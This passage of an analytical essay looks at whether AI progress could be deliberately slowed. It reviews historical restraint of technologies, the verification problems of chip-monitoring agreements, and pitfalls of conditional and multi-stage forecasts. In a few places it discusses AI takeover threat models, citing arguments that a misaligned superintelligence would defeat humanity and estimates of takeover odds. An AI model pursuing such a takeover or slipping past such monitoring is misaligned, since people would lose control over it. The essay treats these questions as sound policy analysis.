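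Wang can affect the path. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) recounts that Meta hired him in 2025 as part of a deal in which it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of his company, Scale AI. He says Meta delayed the launch of its Muse AI by months for safety, which is a deliberate slowdown, though a very small one. He also says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has urged all AI companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on AI that improves itself. That would weaken one of the causes of the current acceleration.

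But Wang didn't promise that Meta would slow down. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed this out and added that Wang hadn't asked the government to step in either. Fithian would halt the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that Wang doesn't say whether Meta's approach is part of the default path.

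Leaders at other companies have gone a little further. Expansión reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development that would depend on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models. On 19 November, as Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei defended his company's commitment to adjust the pace of its training and releases according to safety conditions. In January he had called a substantial slowdown of AI untenable. His two positions are compatible, since one company can adjust its own pace without expecting its rivals to follow, but such a commitment is far from an industry-wide slowdown.

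The companies' joint agreement is voluntary. In September, Meta, Anthropic and others signed a White House accord that provides for internal and external reviews of their AI, according to NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might find a reason to delay a release, but a company with an excellent safety team and a strict auditor could still train its next model as fast as it likes.

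The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be much stronger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new government department to oversee AI. It would legally bind companies, but it wouldn't bind China, and Congress hasn't passed it. If both houses did, it would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

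In a statement from his office on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue this when it leads the G20 in 2027. So far this is an invitation to negotiate and binds nobody. A treaty on human control wouldn't necessarily slow AI development unless governments decided they couldn't keep control at the current speed.

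None of these measures currently forces a company to slow down, but a slowdown is likely enough that forecasters shouldn't ignore it. The earlier example gave a 60% chance of arrival by 2028 without a slowdown and 10% with one. If a slowdown has the 5–20% chance that *AI 2040* gives its own plan, the unconditional forecast is between 50% and 57.5%. That is only slightly below 60% because a slowdown is unlikely, but choosing one would still cut the chance of arrival by 2028 from 60% to 10%.

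## Whether societies have refused, delayed or redirected technologies

Knowing roughly how often societies have held technologies back makes it easier to judge the chance of a slowdown. Determinists have collected examples of inventions that several people made at about the same time, while their critics have collected examples of technologies that people could have pursued and didn't. These examples show that both things happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often.

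### Counting simultaneous inventions

The determinist argument from telephones and jet engines draws on a century of lists of simultaneous inventions. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at roughly the same time. According to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Given railways and electric motors, they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

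By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had some 260 cases of multiple discovery. He went further and claimed, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. One reason to believe this is that scientists often drop a project when they learn that someone else is ahead, so many duplicates never appear in print. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because any discovery with one known discoverer can be counted as a multiple that the others abandoned.

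Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed. If funders supported few enough people, Merton wrote, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. People who want to slow AI hope for a similar delay.

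### What the lists leave out

A list of simultaneous inventions also has to be compared with the number of inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts at this comparison. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of academics said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests about a 2.5% chance of being beaten over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure they work out, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent team. For American patents the figure was only about 0.02%. If someone dropped a typical project and the chance of anyone else finishing it stayed at 2–3% a year, more likely than not nobody would finish it within twenty years.

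Famous inventions often had more than one potential inventor. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) checked whether other people had worked on each of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases (55%), someone else had at least described a version that might have worked. In 72 cases (38%), more than one person succeeded or came close. Clancy also finds that important ideas attract more competitors. If the chance of someone else making a discovery is 10% a year, the chance that nobody else makes it in twenty years is 12%.

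Transformative AI is about as obviously important as a technology can be, so if one AI company gave up, another would probably succeed. But we can't tell from the lists what would happen if governments stopped every AI company at once.

Potter's sample also came from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions that changed history, so it couldn't include anything people decided not to build. The same is true of the older lists. Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several of them into 1,546 cases and found that the numbers of cases with two, three, four or more inventors fit a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur at random. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are largely interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes cases where the event never occurs. If possible discoveries had one discoverer each on average, about 37% would have none,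 and nobody can check this figure against a list of actual discoveries.

The totals also depend on what counts as the same invention. Potter counts Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent as an earlier version of the transistor, although Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time. Twenty-three inventors made incandescent light bulbs before Edison, but their bulbs used different filaments, wires and currents. During the Second World War, six teams independently found a formula for the amount of material needed for a nuclear chain reaction, which Kelly calls inevitable. But four of the teams treated the formula only as theory, and of the two that used it in experiments, one built a bomb, which mattered far more to the world than the formula did.

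Inventors who arrive at similar ideas may not be working independently. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied engineers from 53 firms who developed mobile phone standards together. Meeting in person and discussing ideas made similar inventions up to about five times as likely, although the chance remained low, at 2.3 percentage points or less. They also note that historians dispute whether Bell and Gray invented the telephone independently. AI researchers read each other's papers and move between companies, so some of the simultaneous progress in AI may depend on such contact. A government that restricted this contact could slow several companies at once.

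### Lists of technologies that people gave up

Lists of technologies that people have resisted are much newer. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that if people fear a machine that could wipe out humanity, they should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building it. Grace co-founded the research group AI Impacts, whose *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them, so a company that abandons a product because it might lose money doesn't count.

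*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, lists three cases the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It also lists eleven plausible cases the group hasn't investigated, including fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

The potential gains were very large. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. However, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives uncertainty about who would receive these gains as the biggest reason to doubt the cases. Forgoing a technology is weaker evidence of restraint when most of the gains would have gone to other people. For example, a faster Covid vaccine trial could have saved thousands of lives without earning Pfizer much more money.

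Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected a broader set of cases. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology, and also covers long delays. Inventors in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". Maas estimated that the full list had about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more analysis.

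Some of the candidates probably weren't refusals. The essay says that early electric cars lost out partly because drivers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further without stopping. Maas warns of the opposite mistake, that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they forget technologies that nobody built or assume afterwards that these could never have worked. Telling which mistake someone is making about a given case takes detailed research, which most of the 160 candidates haven't had.

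### Human reproductive cloning

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States still has no federal law that specifically bans it. The company Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence, and nobody has credibly shown one since.

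The refusal to clone humans has lasted almost thirty years, though technical difficulty explains part of it. It took until 2018 for scientists to clone monkeys by the method used to create Dolly the sheep. Cloning work has also been redirected. Companies clone pets, horses and cattle, while many medical researchers have switched to stem cells made from ordinary adult cells, which don't require cloning an embryo.

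A clinic could probably hide an attempt to clone a person, but it would have little reason to, because anyone who wanted fame for it would have to show the child, and a DNA test could check the claim. The incentive to clone is also weak, since most infertile couples have other options, and Barnett and colleagues are right that a country would wait decades for any advantage. We can therefore infer little from this case about technologies that could make a company rich within a year.

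### Nuclear power

Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power, the United States slowed it down, and France built a lot of it. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and shut the last one in 2023. In the United States, regulation increased the cost of building a plant tenfold, according to AI Impacts.

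The group estimates that countries which held back on nuclear power gave up $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year, mostly because burning coal pollutes the air. That is a real sacrifice, but Barnett and colleagues point out that fossil fuels could supply the electricity instead. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would also have gone to the public as better health instead of to the electricity companies. Governments had no trouble enforcing their rules, because a company can't build a nuclear power station secretly.

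The American delay lasted for decades partly because it reinforced itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a roughly constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs discouraged further construction. Restricting the sale of AI might not have the same effect, because a company can keep using an AI for its own research without selling it.

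Nuclear power also shows how much a single accident can matter. After Chernobyl, much of the public wanted no reactors at all, although the accident was a good argument for safer ones. A serious AI accident might likewise lead to restrictions that look politically impossible today, but they might not be the ones experts would choose.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It came into force in 1975, and nearly every country has since joined.

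The Soviet government broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost at once. It set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, known as Biopreparat, and the secret programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

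The treaty had no inspections, and inspectors might have struggled to detect violations anyway, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks a lot like one that grows them for weapons. AI Impacts sees a similar problem with data centres, because it can be hard to tell from outside whether one is training an AI or updating a search engine.

The American response is harder for a determinist to explain. "If we don't build it, someone else will" was true of biological weapons, since the Soviet Union built them, but the United States didn't restart its own programme. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons are slow, hard to aim and able to infect the side that uses them. The United States has refused them for more than fifty years, including the nearly twenty when the Soviet Union only pretended to. A rival's cheating doesn't force everyone else to follow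 if the weapon gives the cheater little advantage.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" ten might have them by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world where as many as 25 countries had them.

By 1975 at most seven countries had nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974, and most experts believe that Israel had built one by the late 1960s. Pakistan and North Korea have since built their own, and the total is now nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

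Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so the small number of nuclear-armed states doesn't show that he was wrong. He made it while discussing negotiations to ban nuclear tests. Those negotiations produced a partial ban in August 1963, and his warning may have helped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. It allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and offered the others civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections, so it redirected many nuclear programmes as well as restricting them.

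Countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, according to Verfassungsblog. If the nine current nuclear states are among them, 71% to 76% of these efforts left no arsenal that still exists. This is the most impressive figure in the literature on technological restraint, because the bomb offers a large military advantage and has no full substitute.

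But the total includes programmes that governments only considered. Several of the countries that stopped were allies of the United States and could rely on American nuclear weapons instead. Others stopped under pressure or attack, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. None of the first five nuclear powers has given up its weapons. Although most countries have refused nuclear weapons for more than half a century, the world as a whole did not, and the first was built in 1945, before anyone had seriously tried to negotiate a ban.

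In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons AI researchers draw from this. One is that rivals won't see a deal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That is sensible advice, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the lead of five countries and nearly every other country signed it. Countries without nuclear weapons had their own reasons to sign, since they wanted fewer of their neighbours to have them.

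### How far the cases carry over to AI

The incentive to build AI is much stronger than in at least three of these cases, and AI companies expect to keep much of the gain. Maas lists several conditions that helped past restraint, including a long and uncertain development path with nothing to sell along the way, or a single institution in charge. AI has many developers, and they already sell each new version. Public dislike also helped. In 2022, Maas thought public dislike of AI was weaker, but it may be growing, since politicians now propose outright bans.

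Mistakes in restricting AI could also do more harm than mistakes in restricting nuclear technology. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so regulation can help a lot even if it misses a few. If a single AI could threaten the whole world, limiting dangerous AI to nine countries, the number that now have nuclear weapons, would be a failure. Inspectors can also verify that a country has dismantled its nuclear weapons, as they did in South Africa. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that nobody could verify that a developer had deleted a dangerous AI, because copies might remain.

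Chips are the main reason to think AI might be easier to control than biological weapons. Training a leading AI takes a very large number of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says monitoring is feasible largely because chip manufacturing is complex and centralised. AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, since nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and large plants to produce it.

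But a given number of chips, unlike a given amount of uranium, can do more each year as algorithms improve. The proposed agreement would therefore restrict some research as well as hardware. *The Closing Window* adds that companies and smaller groups are publishing methods for training one AI across many separate sites, which would make the training easier to hide. Governments could lose the ability to stop AI development even if they later agreed that they should, and nobody knows how many chips, spread among how many owners, it would take for that to happen.

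Monitoring has to detect violations quickly as well as reliably. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause between two countries can hold only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. The West took more than a decade to confirm the Soviet biological weapons programme and survived the delay. But if AI can speed up its own development, a country that cheated for a year might gain a lead that the other could never overcome.

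None of this evidence gives a base rate for a deliberate slowdown of AI. Potter's 55% is the share of completed major inventions that several people pursued, and the figure of three in four nuclear programmes ending concerns later adopters of a weapon that others already had. We can't calculate a percentage from the lists of restraint either, because nobody knows how many tempting technologies people have had the chance to refuse.

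These cases make it unreasonable to rule out a slowdown in AI. Societies have delayed valuable technologies for decades, and most countries have never acquired nuclear weapons. But none of the four cases involved every major power permanently giving up a technology that promised it a quick and very large advantage. So a forecaster who expects a long worldwide halt to AI has to rely on what is unusual about AI, such as its dependence on a few chipmakers or the danger it poses to whoever builds it.

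## The objection that conditional forecasts weaken planning

Nobody has a base rate for a deliberate slowdown in AI, so careful forecasters often say what they expect without a slowdown and leave open whether one will happen. A finance minister could reasonably complain that this is no help, because a budget has only one column of figures for 2028. Each added condition also multiplies the scenarios, until there are too many to plan for. A forecaster who is wrong can say that the condition didn't hold. And officials who are told that everything is conditional will probably wait, which may be the worst response if AI is advancing quickly. On this view, a flat statement such as "superintelligence will arrive in 2027" is more useful than a careful conditional one, even if it is less accurate, because people will act on it.

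### Budgets need one number

Suppose that transformative AI arriving by 2028 would cost a city 100 (in millions of dollars, say) in lost taxes and emergency support for people who lose their jobs. Preparing costs 10 and would cut the loss to 20. If the chance of arrival is p, the city expects to lose 100p if it does nothing and 10 + 20p if it prepares. Preparing is cheaper when:

10 + 20p < 100p

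This is true whenever p is above 10/80, or 12.5%. In the earlier example, the chance of arrival by 2028 was 60% without a slowdown, 10% with one, and 45% on average:

| Chance of arrival | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no slowdown) | 60 | 22 |
| 45% (average) | 45 | 19 |
| 10% (slowdown) | 10 | 12 |

The city can't affect whether there is a slowdown, so it can use the 45% chance and prepare. If governments confirm a slowdown before the city has spent the money, the chance falls to 10%, which is below the threshold, so the city should not spend it.

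A budget can therefore be based on a single average, which conditional forecasts provide once someone estimates the chance of the condition. An average is different from a base case, the single future that a plan assumes. If transformative AI has a 45% chance of arriving by 2028, the most likely future is one in which it doesn't. A city that took this as its base case would spend nothing on preparation, and its expected loss would be 45 instead of 19. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring plans on comfortable futures that seem probable. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Zvi similarly calls a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

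The average is good enough for the city only because 45% is far above the threshold. If preparing cut the loss only to 80, the threshold would be 50%. The city would then prepare at 60% but not at 45%, so it would have a strong reason to find out whether a slowdown was coming. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were 10,000 and spending 10 still removed four-fifths of it, preparing would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.125%. Sarma and colleagues note that people can justify almost any amount of precaution in this way, and that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones.

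A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 60% and the 10%. Suppose it faces the same costs as the city. Without a slowdown it would prepare and expect to lose 22. With one it wouldn't bother preparing and would expect to lose 10, so a slowdown is worth having if it costs less than 12. With the other pair of forecasts that averaged 45%, 48% without a slowdown and 38% with one, the expected losses are 19.6 and 17.6, so a slowdown is worth having only if it costs less than 2. A slowdown that cost 5 would be a bargain on one set of forecasts and a mistake on the other, and a government that had only the 45% couldn't tell which. (All this assumes that the slowdown itself causes the difference between the two forecasts, which takes separate evidence.)

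### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Ten yes-or-no conditions create 1,024 possible futures, too many for a planner to budget for separately. But planners only need to separate futures by the conditions that would change their decision, and can average over the rest. A more serious problem arises when a forecaster lists conditions that must all hold and multiplies their probabilities.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay competition. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less and is already in use on a large scale. This is much stricter than Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The competition's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10%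 to 45%, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by then at 0.4%.

They divided the path into ten steps, estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and then repeated the exercise for 2100:

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
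| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
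| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The cost of running an AGI lowers the 2043 figure more than any other factor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to become at most 100 times more cost-efficient within fifteen years. To be cheap enough, AGI would probably have to use about a thousand times less computation than a brain, though they were very unsure how much it would need.

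The five technological steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the five possible derailments cut that to 0.4%. The arithmetic is valid as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, calls this way of reaching small numbers the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver said Donald Trump would have to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver put Trump's chance at each stage at 50% at best, which comes to 1/64, or about 2%, for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction market prices implied a 75% chance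 that Trump would win the nomination.

An online explainer, *multiple stage fallacy*, describes several mistakes behind such estimates. People don't raise their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones going well. If Trump has passed four stages, he is probably a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so he is more likely to pass the fifth. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, so the final probability falls whenever someone adds a stage. Ten stages at 95% each give an overall probability of 60%, but ten at 75% give 6%.

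Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should reason this way. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk wanted more examples before deciding whether the method usually helps or hurts, and pointed out that businesses use it fairly successfully to estimate how many people will buy something. But a business can measure each step on thousands of customers, while there are no past arrivals of AGI to measure.

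Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and discuss Silver's mistake. They say their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that they adjusted the later probabilities. For example, they assume that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world, and would also face a higher risk of war and regulation. They cite the 41% for 2100 as proof that their framework doesn't always produce tiny probabilities.

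The 41% does prove that, but it doesn't show that the figures for 2043 are properly conditional, and at least one probably isn't. The estimated 30% chance that war derails progress depends heavily on Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made. But by that step, the calculation is already conditional on a massive expansion of chip production, perhaps with many of the new factories outside Taiwan. When a critic raised this online, the reply was that the estimate might rely too much on where factories are today.

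The list is also lopsided, with five ways for events to derail progress but none for events to speed it up, such as a war that makes governments spend heavily on AI. An estimate as small as 0.4% is very sensitive to such omissions. If three omitted events each had an independent 1% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have come later, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 3%. At 5% each, it would be more than 14%.

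*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make. Someone who lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a 10% chance will conclude that the disaster is 65% likely. If the true chance of each is 5%, the answer should be 40%. A long list is a reason to be suspicious of an estimate, whether the list raises or lowers it.

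### How the steps look in late 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their estimates with tasks that were still hard for AI in 2023, including driving, reading medical scans and walking. AI has become much better at all three. They doubted that AI would drive as well and as cheaply as people by 2043. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, and that Waymo found they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Unusual situations, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stressed, still cause trouble. California barred the cars from freeways the same month after several drove into a construction closure.

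In a Swedish trial that Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. The AI helped the radiologists but didn't replace them. Google DeepMind announced in November that a humanoid robot running its models had packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and cheap robots that can do most manual work are still some way off.

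The cost of AI depends heavily on the task. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that GPT-5, a model from 2025, cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a 2026 test by the evaluation group METR, in which six AI models tried to speed up a program that people had already heavily optimised. METR estimated how much someone could spend on each model before a human became better value, and the estimates ranged from nothing to $3,300. Newer models have since come out, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. AI has therefore met the $25 threshold for some work, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require it to do so for nearly all work.

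Chips look like less of an obstacle than they did. The data listed with 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* include a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, which means it more than triples each year.

The most important change is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this was unlikely to happen quickly before transformative AGI, because steam engines, electricity and computer chips had all helped to improve themselves without a sudden takeoff. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, several of the steps have become more likely together, since AI that speeds up research can help to improve algorithms,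 cut costs and design chips. Physical steps, such as building power stations, may still take years.

No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI progress so far. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within ten years to use substantially lower estimates of the risk of derailment. It is much less clear whether regulation will derail progress, because that depends on whether people deliberately slow it down.

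"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" puts the chance at 0.4% and concludes that "we have time" to work out how to keep AI safe. Even if the 0.4% was right, this doesn't follow, because an expensive AI without a body could be extremely dangerous. Without the steps about cost, robots and the expansion of chips and power, the paper's own figures give 9%. Lifland and colleagues now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Such an AI might not meet the paper's definition of transformative AGI for years because it couldn't do physical work such as plumbing.

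### Does an "if" let forecasters escape blame?

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a company delays its next model by three months in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears that year, it will be hard to say whether the forecast has failed, because people could disagree about whether three months is substantial. The complaint about blame is a good one when the condition is this vague.

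Forecasters can reduce the problem by defining the condition precisely and saying how likely it is. If they give a slowdown a 2% chance, they will rarely be able to use one as an excuse. If they give it 50%, readers know in advance that the forecast has an even chance of never being tested. The forecasters have also made a second prediction, about the slowdown itself, which can count against their record.

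Unconditional forecasts also leave forecasters an excuse. A 45% forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2028 is compatible with either outcome, so one result can't prove it wrong. Readers have to score many forecasts to judge a forecaster, whether the forecasts are conditional or not.

The AI Futures Project's record shows how a forecaster can look evasive and still be accountable. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had pushed back its "doom timeline" and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The psychologist Gary Marcus had already dismissed the narrative of *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that its forecasters had been highly uncertain all along and could never confidently predict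 a specific year. This may sound like an excuse, since *AI 2027* has a year in its title.

But Kokotajlo and his colleagues had also published probabilities, which are much harder to explain away. Zvi notes that progress accelerated in 2026 to a degree that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance, so readers can see that he was badly surprised. In February the AI Futures Project also graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025, which it could not have done if the predictions had said only that AI might soon become very powerful.

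### Does "it depends" drain urgency?

A conditional warning can still be very forceful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. They therefore call for an international ban on building it, and suggest that owning more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring should be illegal. A ban would be pointless if everyone were going to die whatever anyone did.

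The main dispute is whether building a superintelligence would lead to disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, which doesn't let them choose its goals. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that provide none. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would defeat humanity, so its makers would get no second try.

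Critics reply that AI companies, unlike evolution, can test an AI, look inside it and retrain it, and might use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on weaker AIs may reveal little about one powerful enough to take over. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent that almost no expert disputes a narrower conditional, that AI could be humanity's last technology if people don't work out how to make it safe. He considers the likelihood of that an open question. The main question is therefore whether anyone can solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence.

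Someone can want a pause without being as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares. Christiano, who gives an AI takeover roughly even odds if nobody holds back, has also called for one, according to Zvi. But the lower the probability, the more the downsides of a ban matter, including any delay to cures and wealth.

Saying "it depends" does make planning less urgent when readers can't affect the condition and decide to wait and see. But the city would gain little by waiting. If it could find out for free whether there would be a slowdown, its expected cost would fall from 19 to (0.7 × 22) + (0.3 × 10) = 18.4, a saving of 0.6. If waiting raised the price of preparing from 10 to 11, the city would pay 1 more in the 70% of cases without a slowdown. That average loss of 0.7 exceeds the saving, so the city would do better to prepare at once. Sarma and colleagues similarly worry that if AGI arrives in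 the late 2020s, governments may have to make their biggest decisions before they have the evidence.

### Choosing which conditions to keep

Forecasters should keep the number of conditions small, because each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases. Three conditions give eight cases, which is already a lot for a minister to read. Forecasters can limit the conditions by asking what news would change the decision, rather than listing everything that might affect the technology.

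People also need to be able to tell whether a condition holds. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" would be better as something like "no law or treaty in force by July 2027 that limits the computing power used to train AI in the United States or China". The narrower wording leaves out informal slowdowns, which is a real loss, but people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether the condition had been met.

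A condition is usually worth including in a forecast only if it is likely enough to matter. If some event has a 1% chance of happening and would cut a 45% chance of transformative AI arriving to zero, ignoring it changes the overall probability by less than half a percentage point. The exception is a condition the reader controls. A president who could bring about a slowdown shouldn't ignore that option just because forecasters think presidents rarely do such things.

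Finally, a condition is worth including only if it could change the best action. The city should prepare whether the chance of arrival is 30% or 60%, so it doesn't need a condition that only moves the chance between those values. It needs to consider a slowdown that would cut the chance to 10%, because its threshold for preparing is 12.5%. If preparing cost 4 instead of 10, the threshold would be 5%, and the city could prepare without considering a slowdown.

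## Whether a conditional forecast shows what an action would do

The difference between two conditional forecasts can reflect the circumstances in which people would take an action, as well as the action's effect. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 60% chance without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Governments might slow AI down mainly in futures where it had already disappointed, since investors would have left and few companies would remain to lobby against a law. Transformative AI would then be less likely in the futures with a slowdown even if the slowdown itself did nothing, so a government can't conclude from these forecasts that slowing down would cut the chance by 50 percentage points.

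P(O given A) is the probability of an outcome O across all cases where A happens, whatever the reason. Statisticians write P(O given do(A)) for the probability of O if someone intervenes to make A happen. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only a little, if at all.

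### How a good policy can look dangerous

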